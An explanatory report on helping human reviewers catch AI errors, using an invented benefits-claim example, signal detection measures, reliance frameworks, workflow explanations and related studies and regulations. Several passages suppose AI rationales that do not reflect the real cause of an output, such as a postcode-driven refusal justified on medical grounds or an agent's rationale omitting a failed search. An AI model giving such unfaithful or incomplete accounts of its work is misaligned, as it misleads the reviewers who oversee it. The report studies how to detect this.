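# Explanations for human reviewers of AI outputs

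## What a reviewer does and how to tell whether review works

In human review, a person called the reviewer checks the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, before or after it takes effect, and must accept, correct or reject it. For example, a benefits officer reads an AI's recommendation to refuse a claim, a radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked as clear, or a programmer reads AI-written code before adding it to a product. Some laws require a human check on consequential automated decisions, and many organisations would want one anyway because AI systems still make mistakes that their developers cannot predict case by case.

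Review is one part of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. Much of this work concerns the system as a whole rather than a single output, as when a developer watches months of results for a slow loss of accuracy or a compliance officer orders retraining. A reviewer mostly does what Gaube and colleagues call error detection, which means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. They rank error detection above taking over when the system fails, and below the level at which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

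Explanations are meant to help the reviewer. A reviewer who knows how the AI reached its output, or what it had to work with, should be better at telling when it has gone wrong. Whether explanations help in practice is an empirical question.

Reviewers check several kinds of output. A predictive score is a number that a statistical model computes from data about a case, such as the probability that a head scan shows a haemorrhage. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text, such as a summary, a recommendation or a computer program. Many language models generate a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that users often see only a summary of this trace. A rationale is a short text in which the AI argues for its output, which it often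 writes after the output is fixed. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software over many steps, such as opening pages and changing files. The record of those steps is called an action trace.

Reasoning cues, such as rationales, traces, citations and highlighted passages, appear with an output and look like reasons for it. A cue is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and many plausible cues are not faithful. A reason is checkable if the reviewer can test it with less effort than redoing the whole task. A date with a page reference is checkable even if the AI didn't use the date to produce the output.

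### A refused claim and four ways it can be wrong

In this invented example, a benefits office uses a language model on disability claims. The model receives the claimant's file, writes a one-page summary and recommends award or refusal. An officer reads both, can open the file, and has about fifteen minutes to review the claim. For one claimant, the model recommends refusal. Its one-paragraph rationale is that the medical evidence does not show that the claimant's difficulties have lasted the required twelve months. The claimant does qualify, and any of four errors could have led to the wrong recommendation.

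- *Missing input.* A hospital consultant's letter arrived late and never reached the model. The summary is accurate about everything the model did receive.
- *Out-of-range case.* The claimant has a rare condition whose symptoms come and go. Nobody ever tested the system on people who have it.
- *Visible slip.* The rationale dates the start of the difficulties to March 2026. The doctor's note in the file gives March 2025.
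- *Hidden cause.* The claimant's postcode drives the result. With another postcode the same file would have produced a recommendation to award, yet the rationale cites only medical evidence.

Only the misread date shows in the text the officer reads. With the other errors, the paragraph can be as fluent and sensible as one written for a correct refusal.

The office could give its officers three kinds of account of the system. A workflow explanation covers the AI's task, the material it received, what happens before and after the task, and who decides. A limits statement covers where the system is known to fail, or how uncertain it is in a particular case. A model explanation covers how the system computes its outputs, in general or in one case. Research on "explainable AI" has mostly concerned model explanations. This is a problem for the benefits office, because officers can't learn from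 a model explanation about a letter that the model never received.

### What a reviewer needs besides knowledge

Even if the officer finds the error, whether the claimant gets the money still depends on other things. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to avert a risk. They hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

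Causal power is the ability to sufficiently influence the relevant part of the world. In the benefits office, it means that the officer's rejection actually stops the refusal letter from being sent. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of one's decision situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so can a monitoring job so dull that a normal person cannot stay focused. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately marks down applicants of colour lacks them, and may make things worse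 even while fully meeting the other conditions.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat all of this as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough, which varies with the setting.

An explanation directly supplies only epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one usually affects. In their list, "system understandability", which covers explainable AI, what-if analyses and log files, helps only epistemic access, while training helps all four conditions.

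Two public programmes show that review can fail for reasons other than poor explanations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A better explanation of the algorithm would not have restored the authority that managers had withdrawn. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with reported income and issued debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued. The EDPS classes this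 as a failure of "fitting intentions", since staff had the power and the understanding in theory.

The separation is not complete, though. Sterz and colleagues themselves note that people may not override a system if they expect to have no good explanation for doing so, particularly when each override requires a report. An explanation that gives the officer something definite to write in that report could therefore help her justify the override to her manager as well as inform her.

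### Challenge, disagreement, override and appeal

A reviewer challenges an output when she rejects or questions it on a stated ground that someone else can check. An officer who only finds a refusal harsh disagrees with it but hasn't challenged it. If she writes in the report that "the rationale says March 2026, and the doctor's note says March 2025", a supervisor can open the note and find out whether she is right. The supervisor can't check a feeling that something is off, though an experienced officer's hunch may still be worth having as a reason to look for a ground.

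A reviewer overrides an output by setting it aside and making a different decision. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that wording into practical questions, such as how the system logs each override. Overriding requires the power to change the decision but no particular reason, while even a junior officer without that power can challenge an output if they have a reason.

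An appeal comes from the person affected by a decision, usually after the decision has taken effect. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing an appeal process by whether that person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. At the start of an appeal, the claimant knows her own life but usually very little about the office, while the officer knows the office but usually very little about her life.

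Grounds also differ in strength. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision. The paper concerns contesting past decisions, but the distinction also suits the officer's review. If the list of documents given to the model contains no consultant's letter, but the claimant's statement mentions one, the officer has enough reason to halt the refusal and investigate, though only the letter itself can show that the claimant qualifies.

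*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds a finer scale. It ranks as strongest the ground that a decision is wrong about the person's actual situation, and next the ground that it is wrong about what the available data warrant. The late letter supports the first ground, because the refusal may have been reasonable given the data but still wrong about the claimant. The misread date supports the second. According to the paper, model explanations combined with human intuition establish neither ground, only weaker points, such as that the system would go wrong on some similar case. The misread date is consistent with this, because the officer uses the rationale to see where to look but needs the doctor's note to prove the error.

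### Catches and false alarms

Judging how good a reviewer is requires many outputs, and two rates provide most of the information. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects. Accepting wrong outputs because the AI produced them is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

In this example, the AI recommends refusal in 100 files and is wrong in 20 of them. If an officer rejects the AI's recommendation, the refusal becomes an award. Three officers could handle the same 100 files as follows.

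| Officer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Suspicious | 16 | 24 | 80% | 30% | 4 + 24 = 28 |

The suspicious officer catches the most errors but also ends up with the most, because false alarms turn right outputs into wrong ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only when catches outnumber false alarms. Here there are four right outputs for every wrong one, so even a modest false-alarm rate offsets much of the benefit of a high catch rate. A more accurate AI makes it harder for review to reduce errors. If only 5 of the 100 outputs were wrong, the selective officer would, at the same rates, catch 3 of them and spoil 9 or 10 right ones. That would leave 11 or 12 errors, compared with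 5 if the officer accepted everything.

The count gives every error the same weight, but a benefits office might not. A wrongful refusal can leave a disabled person without income, while an unwarranted award costs public money. If one wrongful refusal counts for more than four unwarranted awards, the suspicious officer becomes the best of the three. The result also depends on the assumption that a rejection flips the outcome. If a rejection instead sends the file to a colleague for a fresh look, many false alarms only take up time.

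Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who must pick out faint signals from noise, separates two reasons why officers differ. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for oversight. Imagine that each output strikes the officer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. It captures how well the officer can tell wrong from right. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious an output must look before the officer rejects it. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives in compact form, become here:

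d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means reluctance to reject, and a negative c means readiness to. The selective officer has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. The suspicious officer has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. (For the officer who accepts everything the formulas break down, because z(0%) is infinitely negative, and researchers apply a small correction in such cases.)

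The suspicious officer distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones almost as well as her selective colleague, and differs mainly in her criterion for rejecting them. If the selective officer kept her d′ of 1.53 but became strict enough to catch 16 of the 20 wrong outputs, she would also reject about 20 right ones. That would leave roughly 24 errors, more than the 20 there would be without review. An explanation should raise d′ rather than just move the criterion, as telling reviewers to be more critical does.

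Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case in which only the criterion moved, although their reviewers were five language models rather than people. The models judged recommendations, some with a planted error, and the evidence against the error was always visible. As the accompanying account of the AI's steps grew more elaborate, the pooled catch rate stayed between 99% and 100%, while the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, a change that tracking only the catch rate would have missed.

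The largest set of figures here on human reviewers comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets with 1,229 people and 41,809 choices, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When a person's own judgement differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. When they differed and the AI was right, people took its answer only 34% of the time. If keeping one's own answer counts as rejecting the AI's, the catch rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%, and those two averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. (The paper counts acceptance as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.) People in these studies stuck to their own opinion more than they weighed the advice. In 16 further conditions where the AI also gave an explanation, the paper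 found no clear overall pattern of change in either quantity.

### Why agreement, trust and satisfaction mislead

Catch rates are hard to measure because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Organisations therefore use figures they already have, and the easiest to get is how often reviewers agree with the system. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean officers defer to the system too readily, but careful officers would also agree with it about that often if it were wrong one time in twenty.

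The 100 benefit files show that officers can agree with the AI equally often but leave different numbers of errors. The selective officer agrees with the AI on 80 files and leaves 16 errors. An officer who rejected exactly the 20 wrong outputs would also agree on 80 but leave no errors. An officer who rejected 20 right outputs and accepted all 20 wrong ones would also agree on 80 but leave 40 errors.

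Trust scores have a different defect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people may trust an AI more after seeing an explanation without understanding the system any better. Rationales in particular can make people accept more outputs, whether right or wrong. More trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct outputs, and a questionnaire about the system as a whole cannot show which outputs they trust more.

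Ratings of helpfulness are also an unreliable guide to whether explanations improve review. Palod and colleagues showed people AI answers to eight science and mathematics exam problems. Half the answers were wrong, and what accompanied them varied across five groups of 25 participants. Participants rated reasoning traces and their summaries least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Yet people who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, which tied for the best result, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Groups of 25 are too small to establish a ranking, but helpfulness ratings need not match how accurately people judge answers.

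A measure of misplaced trust can improve even when reviewers catch fewer wrong answers. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and 43.9% among those who also saw a one-sided argument for it, which looks like an improvement. But their other figures imply that the catch rate fell from about 47% to about 42%. The argument led people to accept more wrong answers, and false trust fell only because it increased their acceptance of right answers even more. These differences are small for groups of this size, but the same pattern could occur in a large study, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate should be reported together.

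One way to test whether review works is to plant errors. Airport X-ray screening does this with threat image projection, which EDPS describes as a model for other kinds of oversight. Software inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefits office could also plant errors in its queue, as long as no planted file led to a real decision. It would learn most about errors that are easy to fake, such as an altered date in a rationale, and less about those that take longer to fake convincingly, such as a postcode secretly driving the result.

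### Relying on the AI in the right cases

The usual advice to reviewers is to rely on the AI "appropriately", accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this advice conflates two problems. A reviewer may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases.

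They define the reliance level as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one she followed. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, draws the best possible inference and picks the recommendation with the better expected result. A real person's shortfall from that ideal has two parts. Reliance loss is what even an ideal decision-maker would lose if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as this person does. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

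An officer in the benefits office might judge the 100 files unaided and differ from the AI on 40 of them, with the officer right on 16 and the AI right on 24. If she could tell those files apart perfectly, she would follow the AI on 24 of the 40, a reliance level of 60%, and leave 4 errors. If she instead follows the AI on 24 and keeps her own view on 16, but is right on only 6 of those 16, she leaves 24 errors, more than if she had accepted every AI output. Her reliance level is still the ideal 60%, so all of her shortfall is discrimination loss.

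Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help and, in some conditions, with explanations. The explanations brought no significant improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did rely on the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In a second reanalysis, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Their discrimination loss was smaller when they were told how accurate the AI was than when they were shown a heatmap of influential words, while their reliance loss was similar.

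The framework assumes that the person forms her own judgement before consulting the AI, but an officer who starts from the AI's summary may never form one. The ideal is also estimated from the sample itself, which overstates it, though Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions. Despite both limitations, their practical suggestion still holds. Explanations should help people distinguish the cases where the AI will succeed from those where it will fail, and adjusting their overall level of trust is a poor substitute.

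### When an explanation carries information

An explanation can do that only if it tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. In the example of 100 files, 20 of them wrong, a warning sign might appear on 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, which is 12 wrong outputs and 8 right ones. The sign could be a note that the file mentions a document missing from the model's inputs. Seeing it would raise the chance of error from 20% to 60%, because 12 of the 20 outputs that carry it are wrong. Not seeing it would lower the chance to 10%, because 8 of the remaining 80 are wrong. An officer who rejected exactly the outputs with the sign would match the selective officer in the table, with 16 errors left.

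Now suppose instead that every output, right or wrong, comes with a fluent rationale. Of the 100 outputs, 20 are wrong, so the chance of error stays at 20%. The officer may feel better informed after reading the rationale, but its mere presence doesn't help her tell which outputs are wrong.

An officer who checks the dates in a rationale against the file can better tell wrong outputs from right ones, because dates that contradict the file will turn up more often in the wrong ones. Checking helps only with errors that show in the text. If the model writes the same kind of medical paragraph whether or not the postcode changed the result, reading the paragraph more closely will not help.

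The same reasoning applies to how confident the AI appears. An earlier paper, also called *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), derives from a signal-detection model that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. In the benefit files example, an AI that errs on 20 files of 100 and comes with the warning sign leaves 16 errors after review, while one that errs on 18 and gives the officer no sign of which answers are wrong leaves 18 if she accepts every answer.

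In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure the value of a model explanation by how much it improves decisions. They prove that this value is zero for an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the AI's output. The explanation is computed from those inputs and that output, so it can rearrange or lose the information they contain about the truth, but it cannot add any.

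Explanations are worth giving only because real officers are not ideal. No one can absorb a sixty-page file in fifteen minutes, and a highlighted line can draw attention to something an officer might have missed. Even so, most of the useful information tends to be in the file rather than the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated how much four common types of explanation would be worth on their own in a medical decision based on chest X-rays. Each was worth far less than the patient data, so a decision-maker would still need the data to decide well.

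In the proof, the ideal decision-maker also has much that an officer lacks. She knows how often the system errs on each kind of case, including the rare condition nobody tested it on. The officer can't learn that from an explanation of a single computation, however detailed. Even the ideal decision-maker can't discover the late letter if it is missing from the inputs she sees and nothing in them points to it, because no explanation computed from those inputs can reveal that it exists.

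## The AI's role in the workflow

In the benefits example, the consultant's letter never reached the model, and the officer can learn this only from someone who knows how the office handles its files. A workflow explanation would tell her. It has six parts: the task the office set the AI, the inputs the AI had and lacked, the work it replaced, what happens to its output, who decides, and what the office expects the reviewer to add.

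The task given to the model matters because a recommendation to refuse looks like a judgement on whether the claimant qualifies. If the office asked the model only whether the medical evidence shows twelve months of difficulties, the recommendation covers only that narrower question. An officer who doesn't know this will give it too much weight.

The software that sends documents to the model can record each one, which is safer than asking the model what it read, because a language model can generate a plausible list that is wrong. This is harder with an agent that fetches its own material, since the office can't write the list in advance and the reviewer needs the record of the agent's steps. Nobody can list every missing document, but the office can state a cut-off date and the kinds of material it never sends, and ask the officer to compare the list of documents sent with the file.

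The person whose step the AI took over often did more than the step officially required. A caseworker who read a whole file to summarise it might have noticed that the claimant mentioned a consultant whose letter was missing. The office lost that check when it gave the summarising to a model, and an officer who remembers the old arrangement may assume that someone still makes it. She can be wrong about later steps too. If she believes a quality team looks at every refusal, she has less reason to be thorough.

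She also needs to know whether the decision is really hers, and whether "review" means redoing the assessment, checking the summary against the file, or looking only for things the model could not have known. She can't do all three in fifteen minutes per claim, and if the office doesn't choose, each officer will choose differently.

### A workflow explanation for the refused claim

For the invented claim, the office could put this note above the model's summary:

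> We gave an AI the eleven documents listed below and asked whether the medical evidence shows twelve months of difficulties. It wrote the summary and recommended refusal. It did not receive phone notes or anything that reached us after 3 September. A caseworker used to read the whole file and write the summary, but nobody has done that for this claim. You decide whether to accept the recommendation. If you do, the refusal letter goes out tonight; if you reject it, we pay the claim. We are asking you to compare the list with the file and to consider what the claimant says about daily life, which we did not ask the AI to weigh.

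The list of documents and the cut-off date are specific to this claim. Without them, the note would be the same on every file, and officers would have little reason to keep reading it. A vaguer sentence, such as "the AI reads the claimant's file", could do harm because it describes what the office intended and is false for this claimant.

### How it differs from model explanations and governance information

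If the office replaced its language model with a different one, or with a trainee who received the same documents and question, the note would need only a word or two changed. A model explanation would need to be completely rewritten, because it concerns one particular system. The doctor's report is on the list of documents the model received, but only a model explanation could establish whether it affected the recommendation.

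The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) holds that explainability can help operators understand a system without equipping them to notice when it doesn't suit a particular situation, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Suitability depends partly on what users asked the system to do and what they gave it, so judging it takes some knowledge of the workflow.

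Auditors need governance information, which covers how an organisation chose, tested and approved a system and how it monitors the system. An officer may be reassured to learn that the office tested its model for bias in May, but this does not help her review the file in front of her. Some facts, such as who has the authority to reject a recommendation, belong in both governance information and explanations for reviewers.

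The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*. The first kind demonstrates good governance in the design and use of a system, and the second clarifies the result of a particular decision. The ICO applies this distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

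A workflow explanation draws on both sides of ICO's split between process-based and outcome-based explanations. The list of documents behind a decision is outcome-based, because ICO puts the input data for a specific decision, and its sources, on that side of the data explanation. Information about who decides belongs to the responsibility explanation, which ICO treats as, strictly speaking, entirely process-based. A workflow explanation leaves out other material from both sides, such as process-based governance records of how a developer vetted the training data, and outcome-based model explanations of which variables drove a result.

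The two schemes differ because they serve different purposes. ICO's guidance is mainly about justifying a result to the person it affects, although it also lists staff who use the AI as a possible audience. An organisation justifying itself has reason to separate evidence that it built the system responsibly from the reasons for a particular result. For a reviewer trying to find an error, it is more useful to separate what surrounded the computation from what happened inside it. ICO's data explanation does, however, support the use that matters most for the late letter, because it is meant to let a person object that the system did not take some relevant data into account.

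### Rules that already ask for the AI's role

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments, even when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of software the directive covers, including software that summarises client information for an officer deciding on eligibility and software that recommends approving or denying a benefit. The model in the running example does both.

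The duty to explain the system's role is fairly recent. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended it, and the April 2023 version of the directive includes it. Under that version, if a system of moderate or higher impact contributes to the denial of a benefit, the department must explain to the client in plain language what role the system had in the decision. The explanation must also cover the training data and the client's own data, with their sources, how the system evaluated the client's data, what it produced, and the main factors behind the decision.

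The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out the proposals before the amendment, kept the explanation of the system's role but moved it into a general description that each department publishes once for everybody. A refused client would receive the main factors behind the decision and an account of how officers used the system's output. That account would help a client who wants to know whether a person really made the decision. The general description would be less useful for finding a late letter, because a public web page can't list the documents in one claimant's file. The adopted wording may differ from these proposals.

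Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people what Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, describes as a right to an explanation of individual decision-making. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision.

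The word "role" is a change from older law. As the ICO summarises it, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires meaningful information about the logic of an AI decision, at least when the decision is solely automated. "Logic" suggests an explanation of the model, while "role" suggests an explanation of the workflow and makes sense even where a human made the decision. It is less certain when people will be able to use Article 86. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that delay significant duties for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, the delay may affect it too.

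Neither rule is for the reviewer. Canada's directive promises its explanation to the client, and Article 86 to the affected person, in both cases after the decision. Reviewers get something else. The 2023 version of the Canadian directive requires departments to train employees so that they can ["review, explain and oversee"](#) 

the system's operations, and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act deal with the people who oversee high-risk systems. Training comes before any particular file and covers the system in general. But an office that can answer a claimant's question about the AI's role must already hold the facts the officer needed, so it could show them to her before the refusal goes out.

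### Which errors it exposes

For the refused claim, the note is most useful for revealing the missing input. The officer can compare the note's list of inputs with the file and the claimant's statement and notice that the model never had the consultant's letter, which is enough reason to halt the refusal.

The note mostly doesn't reveal the other three errors. The eleven papers may fully document the claimant's rare condition, and the fact that nobody tested the system on people with that condition belongs in a limits statement. The note doesn't reveal the misread date either, though it does warn the officer that no caseworker has checked the summary. The postcode is on the claim form, so the officer can infer that the model received it, but the model received every other claimant's postcode too. If the office removed addresses before sending the documents and told the officer, she could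 rule out the postcode itself, but not other details that reveal where someone lives, such as the name of a doctor's surgery.

A workflow explanation also exposes two kinds of mistake outside the original four. One is giving the model the wrong task. Suppose the benefit rules accept evidence from carers as well as doctors, but the office asked the model only about medical evidence. The model may have answered that question correctly, and both its rationale and a perfectly faithful model explanation would look sound. An officer who knows the rules can spot the mistake by reading what the office asked. The same mistake would affect every claim that depends on a carer's evidence, so a single challenge could correct many decisions.

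The other mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an officer starts out undecided, and a doctor's report favours refusal by three to one. She should now be 75% sure that refusal is right. The model also recommends refusal, based solely on the same report. If she treats the recommendation as a second, independent opinion of equal strength, she multiplies three by three, reaches odds of nine to one, and becomes 90% sure. If she knew the recommendation was based only on the report, she would stay at 75%. In practice the model usually has other inputs and may interpret the report better than she does, so the right figure can lie somewhere in between. To estimate it, she needs to know what evidence she and the model both used.

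She cannot tell from any of this whether the output is wrong. A mismatch between the list and the file is a warning sign of the kind described earlier. It justifies reading the file, but not reversing the decision without doing so. A match is limited reassurance, because a recommendation can be wrong for reasons that a list of documents cannot show.

### Faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania created something close to a natural experiment on missing inputs. Workers on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records about the people involved to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool flagged a case for mandatory investigation if it scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or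 more, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. The tool had therefore scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of referrals to investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. Their suspicion was usually justified, since after investigators visited the families, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared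 with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high, and a clear difference appeared only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault, so they set aside 43% of the mistaken flags. This 43% isn't quite a catch rate in the sense used here, since a family with a mistaken flag might still have needed a visit for reasons outside the score.

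The tool showed these workers only a score, without an explanation or any of the inputs, so they could not have spotted the zeros there. But they had the call and the county's records, where the family's history was intact, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages helped, but they were analysing past decisions, so they could not vary the conditions to test this. They also ask whether people who start the job after the tool's arrival would do as well.

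The study is therefore good evidence for leaving reviewers free to consult the original records, but only indirect evidence for telling them what the AI received. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. Workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the neat display and stopped opening the records. This is a reason to give the benefits officer a bare list of documents, which she would have to look up in the file, rather than a digest of their contents, which she might read instead of the file.

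### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

A single fact about the workflow can change how people review. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied only the stated source of an output and the direction of its error. They randomly assigned 1,339 teachers in Greece to four versions of a short online task. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a checklist marking each answer correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The task attributed the mark to either a human colleague or an AI grading system.

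In the harsh versions, four of the answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient versions, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Version | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
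|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (677 teachers) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (662 teachers) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers who believed that an AI had given the harsh mark corrected it less. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient mark, the difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. A separate analysis that combined both versions found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them.

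The evidence for why the effect occurs is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent and responsible, but they call their evidence for this suggestive. They asked about these perceptions after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to a more able grader.

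Because every mark in the experiment was wrong, it can show how far teachers corrected errors, but not how often they would have changed a correct mark. The AI label may have made them worse at telling a fair mark from an unfair one, or less willing to change any mark. The checklist also made the fair mark easy to work out, which is rare in real grading. Goulas and colleagues did this to separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the task.

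A benefits office can't avoid the problem by hiding the AI's involvement, because an officer who doesn't know that a model wrote the summary can't ask what information the model lacked. The wrongful refusal in the running example is also an overly harsh error, the kind for which the AI label worsened teachers' reviews in Greece. We don't know whether benefits officers would react as the teachers did. If they would, the statement "an AI recommended refusal" might by itself make review slightly worse, and the rest of the note would have to make up for it by giving the officer something to check.

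### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test that by varying workflow information alone. The nearest design is a trial that the same team registered in September 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). The team planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers to grade short examples of pupils' work. For each example, a teacher would see no AI suggestion, an AI's suggested grade, or the same grade with brief context about the task and the marking scheme plus a one-sentence rationale. Some suggestions would be deliberately wrong so that the trial could measure whether teachers reject bad advice while keeping good advice. The registry lists no results.

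This design would fill the main gap in the earlier experiment by including correct suggestions. But it adds the context and the rationale together. If teachers who see both reject more of the wrong grades, nobody will be able to tell whether knowing the task or seeing the rationale helped them.

A cleaner test would give two groups of officers the same files, recommendations and rationales, but give only one group an accurate list of what the model received. Some recommendations would be wrong because the model lacked a document, and others because it misread a date. In some cases with correct recommendations, the model would also lack a document, but one that makes no difference to the claim. If the list works as intended, officers who have it should catch more of the missing-document errors than officers who don't, and about as many of the misread dates. The cases where the missing document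 makes no difference would show how many false alarms the list causes.

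## Reviewing an agent's work from a record of its steps

The benefits office could replace its language model with an agent that searches the office's records itself, opens what it finds, writes the summary and recommends award or refusal. The officer would then need the action trace to see what the agent did on this claim.

An action trace lists each step in order, usually with its target and result, such as a search and what it returned or a file and how the agent changed it. The office provides the workflow explanation, most of which applies to many claims. From it, the officer might learn that the agent can search the records system but not the phone notes. The trace would show that on this claim the agent searched for hospital letters at 10:14 and found none. The agent's rationale for the refusal may omit the failed search.

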